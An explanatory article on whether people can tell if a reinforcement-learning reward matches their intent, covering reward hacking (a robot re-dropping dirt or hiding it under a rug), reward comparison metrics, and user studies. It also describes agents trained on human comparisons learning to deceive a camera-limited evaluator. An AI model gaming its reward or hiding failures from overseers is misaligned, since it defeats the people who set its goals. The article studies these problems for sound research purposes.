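# Can people tell whether a reward function matches their intent?

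## What it means for a reward to match an intent

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to a high score. The score comes from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step or outcome. Engineers train robots, game-playing programs and language models this way. Training pushes the agent towards whatever behaviour scores highest under the rule, whether or not the person who wrote or approved the rule intended that behaviour. Somebody therefore has to judge whether the reward function expresses what the person meant.

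### The cleaning robot

The textbook example is a robot that earns one point for each unit of dirt it picks up. Russell and Norvig (1995) gave an early version in a footnote in *Artificial Intelligence*, where they noted that a clever agent scored on the amount of dirt it cleans up will bring in a load every morning and clean it away. In the *Intelligent Agents* chapter of a later edition, the robot dumps the dirt it has collected back on the floor and picks it up again.

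A version small enough to work through has two dirty squares and eight time steps. At each step the robot can collect one unit of dirt, drop one unit back on a clean square, or wait. A trajectory is a complete record of the states the robot passes through and the actions it takes. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing actions. Training maximises the return, which is the sum of the rewards over the episode. The owner cares about a clean floor, and *Intelligent Agents* proposes measuring this with one point for every clean square at every time step. A task metric is a measure of success that the designer cares about. It may differ from the training reward, which many papers call the proxy.

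| What the robot does in eight steps | Task metric (clean squares, summed over steps) | Return at one point per unit collected | Return with a fine of two points per unit dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans both squares, then waits | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| Cleans both, then drops and re-collects one unit three times | 12 | 5 | −1 |
| Cleans one square, then waits | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Waits throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 |

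Suppose a cleaning robot earns one point for each unit of dirt it picks up. A robot that picks up two units and leaves the floor clean earns two points, while one that keeps dropping dirt and picking it up again earns five points after five pickups. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls this reward hacking, where an easy solution formally maximises the objective but defeats the designer's purpose.

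Most systems also discount rewards, multiplying each one by a factor γ, slightly below one, for every step of delay. The return is then the sum of γ<sup>t</sup>r<sub>t</sub>, where r<sub>t</sub> is the reward at step t, counting from zero. Without discounting, the robot earns two points whether it cleans at once or leaves both squares until the last two steps. With γ = 0.9, it earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 if it cleans at once and about 1.01 if it waits. Discounting does not fix the flaw, since the dropping robot still earns more, about 3.7.

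### Two meanings of "match"

Suppose the owner notices the trick and adds the fine in the last column. Each drop now loses more reward than the later collection earns, and with discounting, the best policy is to clean both squares immediately and stop. The reward now matches the intent in one common sense, because the best policy under it is the intended one.

Under the other common definition, a reward matches an intent if it ranks all trajectories, including the bad ones, as the person would. The reward with the fine does not meet this definition. By the owner's measure, the robot that drops and re-collects dirt keeps the floor far cleaner than the robot that never moves (12 against 0), but with the fine it earns less reward (−1 against 0).

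How a reward ranks behaviours that nobody wants can affect what an agent learns. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, point out that designers cannot assume an agent will find the best policy, because training often settles on a worse one. The ranking of imperfect policies then affects which one the agent ends up with. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give the related example of a grid world with a goal and a fire. The instruction to reach the goal quickly doesn't specify whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still forever, and most people would want that settled. They therefore let a task be defined as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering over policies, or an ordering over trajectories. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*,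 add that when an agent learns while in use, its owner has to accept everything it does during learning. They use the term reward alignment for the degree to which a reward preserves a person's preferences, and measure it with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which ranges from −1 to 1.

The ranking test is harder still to pass because a full ranking has to cover chance mixtures of outcomes as well as single trajectories. In a driving example that Muslimani and colleagues use, a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, which is a sensible order. But a policy that crashes one time in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked, and few car owners would prefer it. A reward that passes the ranking test also passes the best-policy test, because it ranks the person's favourite policy first. The fined cleaning robot shows that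 a reward can pass the best-policy test and still fail the ranking test.

An intermediate standard forbids reversals but tolerates ties. Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Their example is a robot with three rooms to clean. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives one point per room meets this standard, because any two rooms are worth more than any single room. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy fails, because it scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, though they are worth 2.5 against 3. The text of the proxy is identical in both cases, so whether a reader is right to approve it depends on how the owner values the rooms.

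Whether a reward matches an intent also depends on the environment. If the cleaning robot cannot drop dirt, then one point per unit (with discounting) makes prompt cleaning the best policy, even without a fine. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes an engineer who writes a navigation reward with grass and dirt paths in mind. The robot then meets lava, which the reward does not cover, and drives through it. Someone judging a reward therefore has to know what the agent can do and what it will encounter, and this information is not in the reward function.

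For some intents, no reward of the standard kind will match. Abel and colleagues proved this for some tasks of each of their three forms, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) restates their examples. In a housework version of one example, the owner wants a robot to mop one room and vacuum the other, and either room can be the one it mops. If both ways of splitting the work earn the maximum reward, then mopping both rooms does too, because the reward in one room cannot depend on what the robot did in the other unless the state records it. An owner who rejects every candidate reward for this job is therefore right.

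### Rewards that also teach

Besides defining the task, a reward can provide what Abel and colleagues call "bread crumbs" for learning. A robot that earned a point only when the whole floor was clean might wander for a long time before it earned anything. Practitioners therefore add rewards for intermediate steps, which is called reward shaping. An obvious choice is a point per unit of dirt collected, but this also lets the robot earn points by dropping dirt and collecting it again.

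One form of shaping avoids this. The designer assigns each state s a potential Φ(s), such as the number of clean squares, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. Collecting dirt then raises the score, and dropping it removes the gain. Over an endless run, the added terms sum to a constant that depends only on the starting state, so the best policy stays the same. Muslimani and colleagues prove that the ranking also stays the same, as long as the trajectories share a starting distribution. A shaped reward is still harder to check, because some of its lines don't describe the task and the reader has to work out whether they are harmless.

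### Written, learned and programmed rewards

The cleaning reward is hand-written. A person chose its terms and weights, and another person can read them. A reward can also be learned from human comparisons. People say which of two stretches of behaviour is better, and a neural network learns to predict their answers and then supplies the reward. Nobody can read such a network as they would a formula, so people have to judge it by comparing and watching.

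A third source is the programmatic check. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, advises basing the reward for generated code on execution whenever compiler or unit-test results are available. In the coding experiments of *RLAnything* (2026), the reward is the share of unit tests that the code passes; for agents that operate a computer, people typically write the checking scripts. These rewards are objective in the sense that the same program always gets the same score, but somebody still chose what to check. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for scoring robot behaviour, notes that a run can satisfy a check on the final state exactly and still fail the task. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) recreates this problem in a five-by-five grid with four patches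 of dirt and a bin. The proxy reward counts cells that do not register as dirty, so laying a rug over the dirt raises the score just as picking it up does. The true reward counts only dirt delivered to the bin. Ten years earlier, Amodei and colleagues had imagined a similar robot that covered messes with material it could not see through.

### Four tasks and three kinds of judge

"Judging a reward" can mean several different tasks. Writing a reward means turning an intent into a rule. Reading one means predicting what an agent will do under that rule. An owner who reads "one point per unit of dirt" has to realize unaided that the agent could drop dirt and collect it again. Choosing between candidate rewards is easier in one respect, because comparing them draws attention to their differences, but the comparison won't reveal this problem if every candidate gives points per unit.

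A person can watch a trained agent and say whether its behaviour is acceptable, which requires no code. An owner who would never have foreseen the dropping trick would probably spot it within a minute. Muslimani and colleagues note two drawbacks. Somebody has to train an agent first, which takes computing time, and designers may end up tuning the reward to one learning algorithm or one configuration of the environment. Behaviour also depends on training as well as the reward, so a robot that stands still may have a sound reward and poor training, and a robot that cleans well may not have discovered the trick yet.

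Whether people can tell if a reward matches an intent depends as much on who is judging as on the task. A lay user has no training in reinforcement learning and wants the agent to do something. A practitioner has that training and designs or selects rewards. A domain expert, such as a clinician, knows the task but not necessarily the method. In real applications, according to Muslimani and colleagues, the domain expert states preferences and constraints, and the practitioner finds a reward to fit them. The practitioner is then judging against somebody else's intent, and may misunderstand it even while foreseeing every way the agent could exploit the reward. The expert knows the intent but may not foresee those exploits.

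### Why approval has become the main job

A practitioner who writes a reward by hand at least knows why each term is there, but a language model can now write the reward and leave the person only to approve it. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) observed that writing a reward is an unintuitive way to state a preference. It is hard, for example, to write a formula for a "versatile" negotiator. They let users give a description or a few examples of what they wanted instead, and a language model scored the agent's behaviour against that. In newer systems, the language model writes the reward function itself, as code, from a plain request. Language models have also begun to write programmatic checks. In *RLAR* (2026), a language-model agent writes the scripts that score answers in mathematics and programming.

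*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires generated reward code to compile, run and reflect the original intent. Software can test the first two. For example, the automatic tests in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) cover successful execution and the shape and type of the output. Intent is harder to check, and reading the accompanying explanation may not help much, because generated code can depart from the design idea that came with it. *RF-Agent* (2026) deals with this by having the model summarise the code afresh. This makes the summary match the code but doesn't show whether the code matches the request.

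Where a task metric exists, it can stand in for a person's judgment of the reward, but the metric may also fail to match what the person intended. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports a generated reward under which a simulated humanoid threw a package to its target. The benchmark counted the throw as a success, though the instruction was to push the package. Someone who had asked for a gentle delivery would have had to notice the throw by watching the humanoid, or by reading code they had not written.

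### What "reliably" requires

A person who approves a sound reward may have judged well or guessed well. Someone guessing would pick the right reward half the time from two candidates and a quarter of the time from four. For approve-or-reject decisions, the baseline depends on how many of the rewards are sound. If nine in ten are, a judge who approves everything is right 90% of the time but catches no flaws. Wan and colleagues ask researchers who validate automatic judges to count false positives and false negatives separately, and studies of human judges should do the same. They also ask for the number of trials behind each rate. Many user studies are small. Muslimani and colleagues, for example, had eleven participants. If eleven people each chose between two rewards by tossing a coin, there would be about an 11% chance that at least eight of them were right.

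Accuracy on familiar cases is not enough either. Without the dropping robot, one point per unit ranks the three remaining trajectories in the table exactly as the owner does. A judge who saw only those three would have good reason to approve the reward, and training would then find the fourth. Wan and colleagues distinguish between uses of a score on this basis. When a score only sorts a fixed collection of behaviour, its errors tend to average out, but an agent in training searches for the places where the score is wrong, and one rare place is enough. A reliable judge therefore has to detect flaws that nobody has pointed out. Asking a judge whether the robot could gain by dropping dirt doesn't test this, because the question already identifies the flaw, which is the difficult part.

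Reliability also requires different judges to reach the same verdict on the same reward. Robotics researchers almost always test automatic judges against a person's judgments, but according to Wan and colleagues, they seldom report how often that person errs. Two people who understand a reward equally well may still disagree about it because they want different things. *Intelligent Agents* gives the example of two robots that keep a floor equally clean on average, one by doing a mediocre job all the time and the other by cleaning energetically and taking long breaks. A study can remove this source of disagreement by giving every participant the same written task. Even then, agreement alone is weak evidence that the judges are right, because judges who all overlook the dropping trick will still agree.

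## What theory says reading and comparing can establish

Even a judge who made no careless mistakes would misjudge some reward functions, because the text of a reward function omits some facts that determine what an agent will do, and a handful of trajectories omits others. Mathematical results identify several of these omissions. These results apply to software as well as people, so they help distinguish human error from questions that nobody could have answered with the available evidence.

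### When two rewards amount to the same thing

Suppose an agent is three steps from a goal and gets a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. The direct path gives rewards of 0, 0, 1. Potential-based shaping replaces the reward r with r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). With no discounting (γ = 1) and a potential Φ equal to minus the distance to the goal, each step along the direct path raises the potential by 1, from −3 at the start to 0 at the goal. The rewards on that path become 1, 1, 2, which total 4. A step away from the goal lowers the potential by 1, so its reward is −1. An agent that takes one step back on the way gets 1, −1, 1, 1, 2, which also totals 4.

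Every intermediate potential appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only Φ(goal) − Φ(start) = 0 − (−3) = 3 remains. Every path from that start to the goal gains the same 3, so shaping cannot change which path is better.

The rewards 0, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 2 look like different instructions on paper, although they differ only by a constant. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) draws two rewards for a three-by-three grid that seem unrelated at first glance, and shows that one is a rescaled and shaped copy of the other. Conversely, *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that multiplying a reward by a tiny positive number and by its negative gives two rewards that are almost equal numerically but rank all policies in opposite orders.

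Skalse and colleagues build on a theorem that two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when three operations can turn one into the other: shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and moving reward among an action's possible results without changing the action's expected reward. A reader can check for the first two by algebra, but the third is harder to recognise because it depends on the environment.

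Suppose a robot's vacuum succeeds on half of its attempts at a dirty patch. Two points per success and one point per attempt then have the same expected value, so they rank all policies identically. A reader might still object that the second reward gives the robot points for failing. Now suppose that on another floor the vacuum succeeds nine times in ten on tiles and one time in ten on carpet. One point per attempt would then draw the robot to the carpet, where a patch takes ten attempts to clean on average. The reader's objection is correct only for the second floor, although the text of the reward is the same for both.

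Small changes can also ruin a shaping term. The table starts with the reward that gives 1 at the goal and adds three different bonuses, without discounting.

| What the agent does | Goal only | With shaping | With 1 per step towards the goal | With 1 per step of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks straight to the goal (3 steps) | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Takes one step back on the way (5 steps) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
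| Goes back and forth for 100 steps | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

All three bonuses produce rewards of 1, 1 and 2 on the direct path, so a reader who traces only that path can't tell them apart. The bonus for steps towards the goal differs from shaping only in that it gives 0 for a step away, where shaping gives −1. An agent can therefore go back and forth forever and collect a point on every second step. Even with discounting at γ = 0.99, this earns about 50, while walking straight to the goal earns just under 4.

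A flat bonus, meaning a constant added to the reward at every step, is harmless in a task that never ends because it raises all discounted returns equally. But if the task ends when the agent reaches the goal, the bonus rewards the agent for staying away from it.

A practitioner can confirm by reading that an added term has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and so know without training anything that it leaves the best policies unchanged in every endless discounted task. Gleave and colleagues cite earlier work showing that for any addition of another form, there is some reward and some environment in which none of the original best policies remains best. This matters in practice because shaping is common in rewards for autonomous driving, according to a survey that Muslimani and colleagues cite. But this check covers only the added term, and judging whether the original reward expressed anybody's intent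 requires evidence about what the person wants.

### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient takes that evidence from a ranking. A person orders some trajectories, or chance mixtures of trajectories, and the coefficient records how often the reward's returns put a pair in the same order. Let P be the number of pairs on which the two agree and Q the number they order oppositely. X₀ counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y₀ pairs that tie only for the person. The score is

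σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

Statisticians know this as Kendall's tau-b. Computing it takes recorded trajectories and a ranking, with no trained agent and no known true reward.

Muslimani and colleagues calculate the score for the driving example, with returns of 10 for a safe trip, 4 for a drive with a 10% crash risk, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A cautious person would rank staying parked above the risky drive but otherwise agree with the order of the returns. Four items make six pairs, and the two rankings agree on five and disagree on one, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

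This reward makes an agent reckless. If the agent had to choose between this drive and parking, it would accept any crash risk below about 17%. With crash probability p, driving returns 10(1 − p) − 50p = 10 − 60p on average, which stays above zero, the return for parking, until p reaches one in six. For a drive with a 10% crash risk to rank below parking, the return for a crash has to be lower than −90. For a risk of one in a thousand, it has to be lower than −9,990. If a person would refuse to drive at any risk of a crash, however small, no finite penalty reproduces their ranking.

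Comparing only the three certain outcomes (a safe trip, a parked car and a crash) reveals none of this, because the reward ranks them as the judge does and scores 1. The score would still be 1 if the crash return were −1, although the agent would then accept a crash risk of up to 91%. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines the human-aligned rewards as all those that order every compared pair as the person did. It proves that, with error-free answers, these are exactly the rewards that do best on a training version of the coefficient. In the driving example, they include rewards with crash returns of −1, −50 and −9,990, and the comparisons give no reason to prefer one over the others.

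More comparisons of the same kind would not reveal the flaw in the driving reward; people have to be asked about the gamble itself. The way people compare matters too. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, a 2022 paper, shows that if people prefer whichever stretch of behaviour collected more reward, even unlimited comparisons may fail to identify a reward with the right best policies. This can happen when people answer with no noise at all. The driving example suggests why, since perfectly consistent answers about outcomes that are certain reveal their order but not the size of the gaps between them. People who judge by results would also approve of buying a lottery ticket that happened to win. If they instead judge how far each stretch fell short of the best decisions, exhaustive comparisons do identify a reward with the right best policies.

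The coefficient also gives every reversal the same weight. If the return for staying parked rises from 0 to 11 and the other numbers stay the same, parking beats a safe trip, every other pair agrees with the cautious person, and the score is again 0.67. The original reward produces a car that drives safely whenever it can, while the altered one produces a car that never moves. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell which of these rewards they have. In one condition of their user study, Muslimani and colleagues showed practitioners a plot of the individual disagreements, which would distinguish the two rewards.

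Ties make the score even less sensitive to mistakes in the reward. A reward that gives 10 for arriving and 0 for everything else ignores crashes, so parking and crashing tie at 0 and the risky drive returns 9. This reward's ranking agrees with the cautious person's on four pairs, disagrees on one and ties on one, which gives 3/√(6 × 5), or about 0.55. That is only 0.12 lower than the score for a reward that gives −50 for a crash.

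Harmless changes to a reward, by contrast, mostly do not affect the score. Muslimani and colleagues prove that in discounted tasks that never end, multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a constant to every step leaves the score unchanged. Shaping also leaves it unchanged if both members of each compared pair share a start distribution, because shaping then subtracts the same starting potential from both returns, and the subtraction cancels in the comparison.

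In the goal example, shaping reverses the order of two agents that start at different distances from the goal. With γ = 0.9 and the goal-only reward, an agent one step away earns 1 and an agent three steps away earns 0.81. Shaping adds 1 to the near agent's return and 3 to the far agent's, so the totals become 2 and 3.81. Real recordings also end, which leaves a second remainder, γ<sup>T</sup>Φ(s<sub>T</sub>), where T is the length of the recording. This remainder becomes small only in long recordings. Recordings used for such a comparison should therefore start from the same place and, if they are short, end in comparable places.

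### Measuring the distance to a known reward

If someone already has a reward function they trust, software can measure how far a candidate departs from it without anyone having to rank anything. Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), the first such distance measure that requires no training.

EPIC first converts each reward into a standard version that removes the effect of shaping. It takes the reward for a move, subtracts the average reward for leaving the move's starting state, and adds the discounted average reward for leaving its ending state. It then subtracts a constant. The changes a potential makes to these terms cancel out, so all shaped copies of a reward have the same standard version. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a chosen collection of moves and reports the distance √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0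 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

The EPIC distance can reveal differences that watching a trained agent would miss. Two of the grid rewards in the paper, Path and Cliff, have the same best policy as long as the agent always moves where it intends to, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.27. On a slippery floor their best policies differ, because under Cliff it becomes worth taking a one-point penalty to walk further from a drop with a four-point penalty.

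Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits how much an owner can lose by training on the wrong reward, even in an untried environment. The proof requires the collection of moves to cover those the trained agents will make. To see what happens when it doesn't, they built a reward called Mirage for a maze in which an agent walks round a wall to a goal. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal.

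The estimated distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.00005 on the moves of an expert, who has no reason to go near that spot. This was the same as the estimate for the true reward against itself. The estimated distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.017 on random moves and 0.397 on a mixture of expert and random moves. Expert demonstrations, which are a natural thing to show a judge, were therefore the least informative of the three. Agents trained on Mirage scored about −30 by the true reward, compared with about −5 for agents trained on the true reward.

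Later distances take more account of the environment. DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance) accounts for what the agent's actions can lead to, but Skalse and colleagues object that impossible moves can still affect it. In their three-state example, two rewards agree on every possible move, yet the DARD distance between them is not zero. Their own family of distances, STARC, equals zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. A small STARC distance guarantees that the worst-case loss is small, and a large one guarantees that the loss is large for some pair of policies. EPIC does not provide the second guarantee.

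One test of the distances compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments of 32 states. The correlation between distance and the loss from training on the wrong reward was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD, and 0.86 for the corresponding version of STARC.

These figures come from environments small enough for a computer to enumerate completely. An exact EPIC calculation needs every possible move, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes, so larger environments require estimates from samples, which can be rough. In a simulated reaching task, Skalse and colleagues estimated the STARC distance between a reward and its own shaped copy at 0.90, when the correct value is 0. Their estimate for the reward's exact opposite was 1.71, so the estimates still ranked the two candidates correctly, but a practitioner could not have told from 0.90 alone whether the shaped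 copy was equivalent to the original.

More seriously, all these distances require a reward that already matches the intent, which Gleave and colleagues acknowledge is rarely available outside benchmarks. A distance is still useful for checking that an edit to an approved reward is only shaping. Gleave and colleagues also suggest comparing candidate rewards from different methods, arguing that a large cluster is more likely to be correct because several methods arrived at it. That is reasonable if the methods err independently. But if they all learned from people who overlooked the same way to exploit the reward, the rewards in the cluster will all allow it.

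*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) proposed looking for the shortest test that can establish that an agent's values fit a person's. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, each state where the person's best action beats an alternative rules out some of the weights an agent might have. Many of these constraints are redundant, and the test consists of those left after the redundant ones are removed.

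Muslimani and colleagues object that the method gives only a pass or fail and considers only the best policies. The driving reward would pass the test wherever a safe trip is available, because a safe trip is also the cautious person's best option. It would fail where every drive carries a 10% crash risk, because the cautious person would stay parked. The result therefore applies only to the situations tested. Muslimani and colleagues also list the method among those that need a known true reward.

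### How much a sample can rule out

Outside the smallest environments, every comparison uses a sample of behaviour. Muslimani and colleagues tested how large that sample has to be in Hungry Thirsty, a four-by-four grid world in which an agent must drink before it can eat and should spend as many steps as possible not hungry. They scored 54 rewards on small sets of trajectories and on a full set of 1,200, repeating this 50 times for each small-set size. The average rank correlation with the full set was 0.83 with 12 trajectories, 0.93 with 25 and 0.98 with 100. A correlation of 0.83 means that, ties aside, about one pair of rewards in twelve was ordered differently than in the full set.

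This is encouraging for a person with an afternoon to spare, but the conditions were favourable. The world was tiny, the start was fixed, and the sampling method was designed to draw on agents with low, medium and high returns. The preferences came from the task metric, so they contained no human mistakes.

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, found that the coefficient needed more preferences in a realistic racing game. They used it to predict which of two rewards would train the better agent, as judged by a vision-language model. The predictions were clearly better than guessing only once the coefficient was calculated from about 100 preferences. Their own system had collected at most 40, and they concluded that the coefficient had probably contributed little to its results.

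The two findings differ less than they seem to, because a ranking of 12 trajectories contains 66 pairs. The Hungry Thirsty test also checks something different from the racing test: whether a small sample gives the same score as a large one, rather than whether the score predicts what training will produce. A designer mostly wants to know what training will produce, and the evidence that a small sample can predict this is weaker. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), which scores learned rewards against a known true reward, likewise calls the coefficient a strong measure only for a sufficiently large and diverse set of trajectories.

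A score can be stable and still miss rare flaws. Suppose a flaw is visible in 1% of trajectories and a judge watches 12 random clips. The chance that none shows the flaw is 0.99<sup>12</sup>, or about 89%. The judge would need 299 clips for a 95% chance of seeing it. If all 12 clips are clean, the flaw could still appear in up to 22% of trajectories, at the usual 95% confidence level. These figures are a best case because they assume that the judge recognises the flaw whenever it appears. Choosing varied clips improves the odds, as it did for Mirage, but nobody can be sure of covering a flaw without some idea of where it lies.

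A flaw in 1% of the sample need not stay at 1%. Training moves the agent towards whatever pays, and Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate how much damage this can do. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r over the situations that some reference policy visits. In situations that policy never visits, the two can differ without limit. Elsewhere the guaranteed change in true reward is

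r·m − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − m²),

where m is the gain in proxy reward, and χ² measures how far the trained policy has moved its time away from the reference policy's habits. Both rewards are in standard deviations.

Suppose the proxy reward has a correlation of 0.9 with the true reward, and an agent raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If the agent does this by concentrating on half of the usual situations, in their usual proportions, χ² is 1 and the true reward is certain to rise by 0.9 standard deviations. If it concentrates on 1% of them, χ² is 99 and the true reward could fall by 3.4 standard deviations. A judge who checked the proxy against ordinary behaviour would see a correlation of 0.9 in both cases.

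### What the judge cannot see

These calculations still assume that a trajectory shows the judge everything that matters, which is often false. Suppose an owner watches two cleaning robots through a ceiling camera. One collects all the dirt in eight minutes, and the other pushes it under a rug in five. Both floors look clean at the end, so the owner prefers the quicker robot and will prefer it again in every further pair of clips.

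Lang, Foote and colleagues analysed this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a 2024 paper about training on human comparisons when people see only part of what happens. The value a person attributes to a policy is its true value, plus whatever they overestimate, minus whatever they underestimate. Suppose training maximises the attributed value and arrives at a policy that has a lower true value than the best policy. Its attributed value is still at least as high, so people must either overestimate it more or underestimate it less than they do the best policy.

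Overestimation grows when a policy hides its failures, as in the rug example. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Underestimation shrinks when a policy spends effort making its successes visible, and they call this overjustification when it comes at the expense of the task. For example, a robot might carry every load of dirt past the camera before binning it. Training on the owner's answers is enough to produce either behavior, without any intention on the robot's part.

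Occasional mistakes are less serious. In their follow-up paper, Muslimani and colleagues prove that their training method has the same ideal solution with noisy answers as with clean ones, as long as the judge gets each pair wrong less than half the time. The proof doesn't cover the owner at the camera, who gets the rug comparison wrong every time, and collecting more answers would only repeat the mistake.

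Lang and colleagues show that a designer who knows exactly what the owner can see, and what the owner assumes about the rest, can sometimes correct for the owner's limited view. The owner's comparisons then determine the returns up to a constant. In other realistic cases, some ambiguity remains no matter how much feedback the designer collects.

Hidden events limit watching and comparing behavior more than they limit reading the reward function. For example, a camera cannot show dirt under a rug from any angle, but someone who reads that the reward counts cells that do not register as dirty can ask what besides cleaning would keep a dirty cell from registering.

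## Experiments with lay users who write and read rewards

Someone who reads a reward may still not think of ways an agent could exploit it, such as the rug trick. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested how well people without AI expertise write rewards and predict an agent's behaviour from them. They compared rewards with goals, which are lists of facts that should be true when the agent finishes. They expected people to do better with goals because people state everyday objectives that way.

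### How the experiment worked

The experiment used three simulated tasks. In one, a robot carries a suitcase across a workspace. In another, a robot stacks blocks on a table. In the third, a battery-powered car picks up and drops off a passenger, and has to charge on the way. Each task had six or seven facts, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", and four or five actions, one of which ended the task. Every action was deterministic.

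Participants wrote a reward by filling in a table of 24 to 35 cells, with a score for each combination of a fact and an action. When the agent acts, it receives the scores for that action under every fact that is true at the time. In one example, the agent gets 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase. An introductory video showed how the scores add up to a total.

Fifteen people wrote goals and rewards, and fifteen others predicted behaviour from them. Everyone did all three tasks in both formats, so each group gave 45 answers per format. Most participants were lay users, but five of the writers had taken an AI course and one rated their own AI knowledge as expert.

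The writers watched a video of a behaviour and then specified it. Rani and colleagues checked each reward with value iteration, a method that repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it, until the best action in every state is clear. They counted a reward as correct if the resulting trajectory matched the video. This is the best-policy test, so it did not matter how the reward ranked worse behaviours.

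### What people wrote

| Result in the main study | Goals (45 answers) | Rewards (45 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with nothing superfluous | 2 (4.4%) | 1 (2.2%) |
| Correct, with more entries than necessary | 6 (13.3%) | 16 (35.6%) |
| Correct, but other behaviour scores equally well | – | 4 (8.9%) |
| Incorrect | 37 (82.2%) | 24 (53.3%) |

People got 46.7% of the rewards right but only 17.8% of the goals, the opposite of what Rani and colleagues expected. Rani and colleagues call a reward underspecified if some behaviour other than the one in the video is also optimal. This can lead the agent to behave in ways nobody expected. A reward is overspecified if it singles out the intended behaviour but a table with fewer non-zero cells would do so too. Overspecification can prevent an agent from finding a good solution of its own.

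The 46.7% includes the four underspecified rewards. Without them, 17 of the 45 rewards, or about 38%, singled out the intended behaviour. The extreme case of underspecification is a table of zeros, which gives every behaviour the same return. The behaviour in the video is then among the best, so the reward counts as correct under the paper's definition. Rani and colleagues use this fact to prove that rewards can express some behaviours that goals cannot. They marked goals more strictly, counting a list as wrong if it left out a necessary fact. The fairer comparison is therefore 38% for rewards against 18% for goals.

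The most common mistake with goals was to list facts that were true partway through the video but not at the end. In the suitcase task, for example, people might list "the robot is holding the suitcase" although the robot had put it down by the end. This makes the goal impossible to achieve, because the robot cannot have delivered the suitcase and still be holding it. These participants had described a procedure instead of an outcome. A reward table can represent a procedure, because points for picking the suitcase up do not conflict with points for putting it down somewhere else.

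Rani and colleagues had also predicted that people would more often leave out too much than put in too much, but the reverse happened with both formats. According to the paper's text, about three quarters of the wrong goal lists contained incorrect facts, although the results table labels all the wrong answers as incomplete. The paper gives no similar breakdown for the 24 wrong rewards. Their writers may have forgotten something, added something harmful or misjudged the size of a score, and these mistakes would need different remedies.

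Two follow-up studies tried to explain the poor results for goals. In the first, animations in the videos marked facts as they became false. The five participants got 11 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 rewards right, so the way the videos presented the facts probably explains much of the low score for goals in the main study. In the second, fifteen people worked only on the suitcase task and scored each fact without reference to actions. They got 10 of 15 right in both formats.

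Rani and colleagues conclude from the second follow-up that including actions in the table helps people, and that scoring facts alone is harder. The figures only weakly support this. People wrote correct rewards more often in this follow-up than in the main study (67% against 47%), although the comparison is rough because the main study covered three tasks. However, rewards no longer had an advantage over goals.

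The paper reports no significance test for the accuracy of what people wrote, and the samples are small. With 10 correct answers out of 15, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 85%. For the 21 correct rewards in the main study, the range is about 33% to 61%, and it would probably be wider if it accounted for each person giving three answers.

The writers had the advantage of seeing the exact behaviour they had to specify, whereas the owner of a cleaning robot usually starts with an idea of a clean floor and no recording of how to achieve it. But the writers could not see what an agent would do under their reward, so they had no chance to notice and correct mistakes.

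### Effort and confidence

Writing a reward took 149 seconds on average, compared with 82 for a goal. People rated the mental demand of rewards at 12.7 on a scale from 0 to 20, and that of goals at 9.4. Thirteen of the fifteen writers found goals easier, and eleven found them more intuitive.

They also rated their own performance at 14.2 for goals and 10.2 for rewards. Higher ratings seem to mean better performance, since they came with less effort and frustration. The writers therefore felt more successful with goals, although they got only 18% of them right. People who thought aloud in a small pilot reacted similarly. One comment on the goal task was "super easy", and one on the reward task was "I'm very bad at this". Someone's confidence in a specification may depend more on how comfortable they are with the format than on whether the specification is right.

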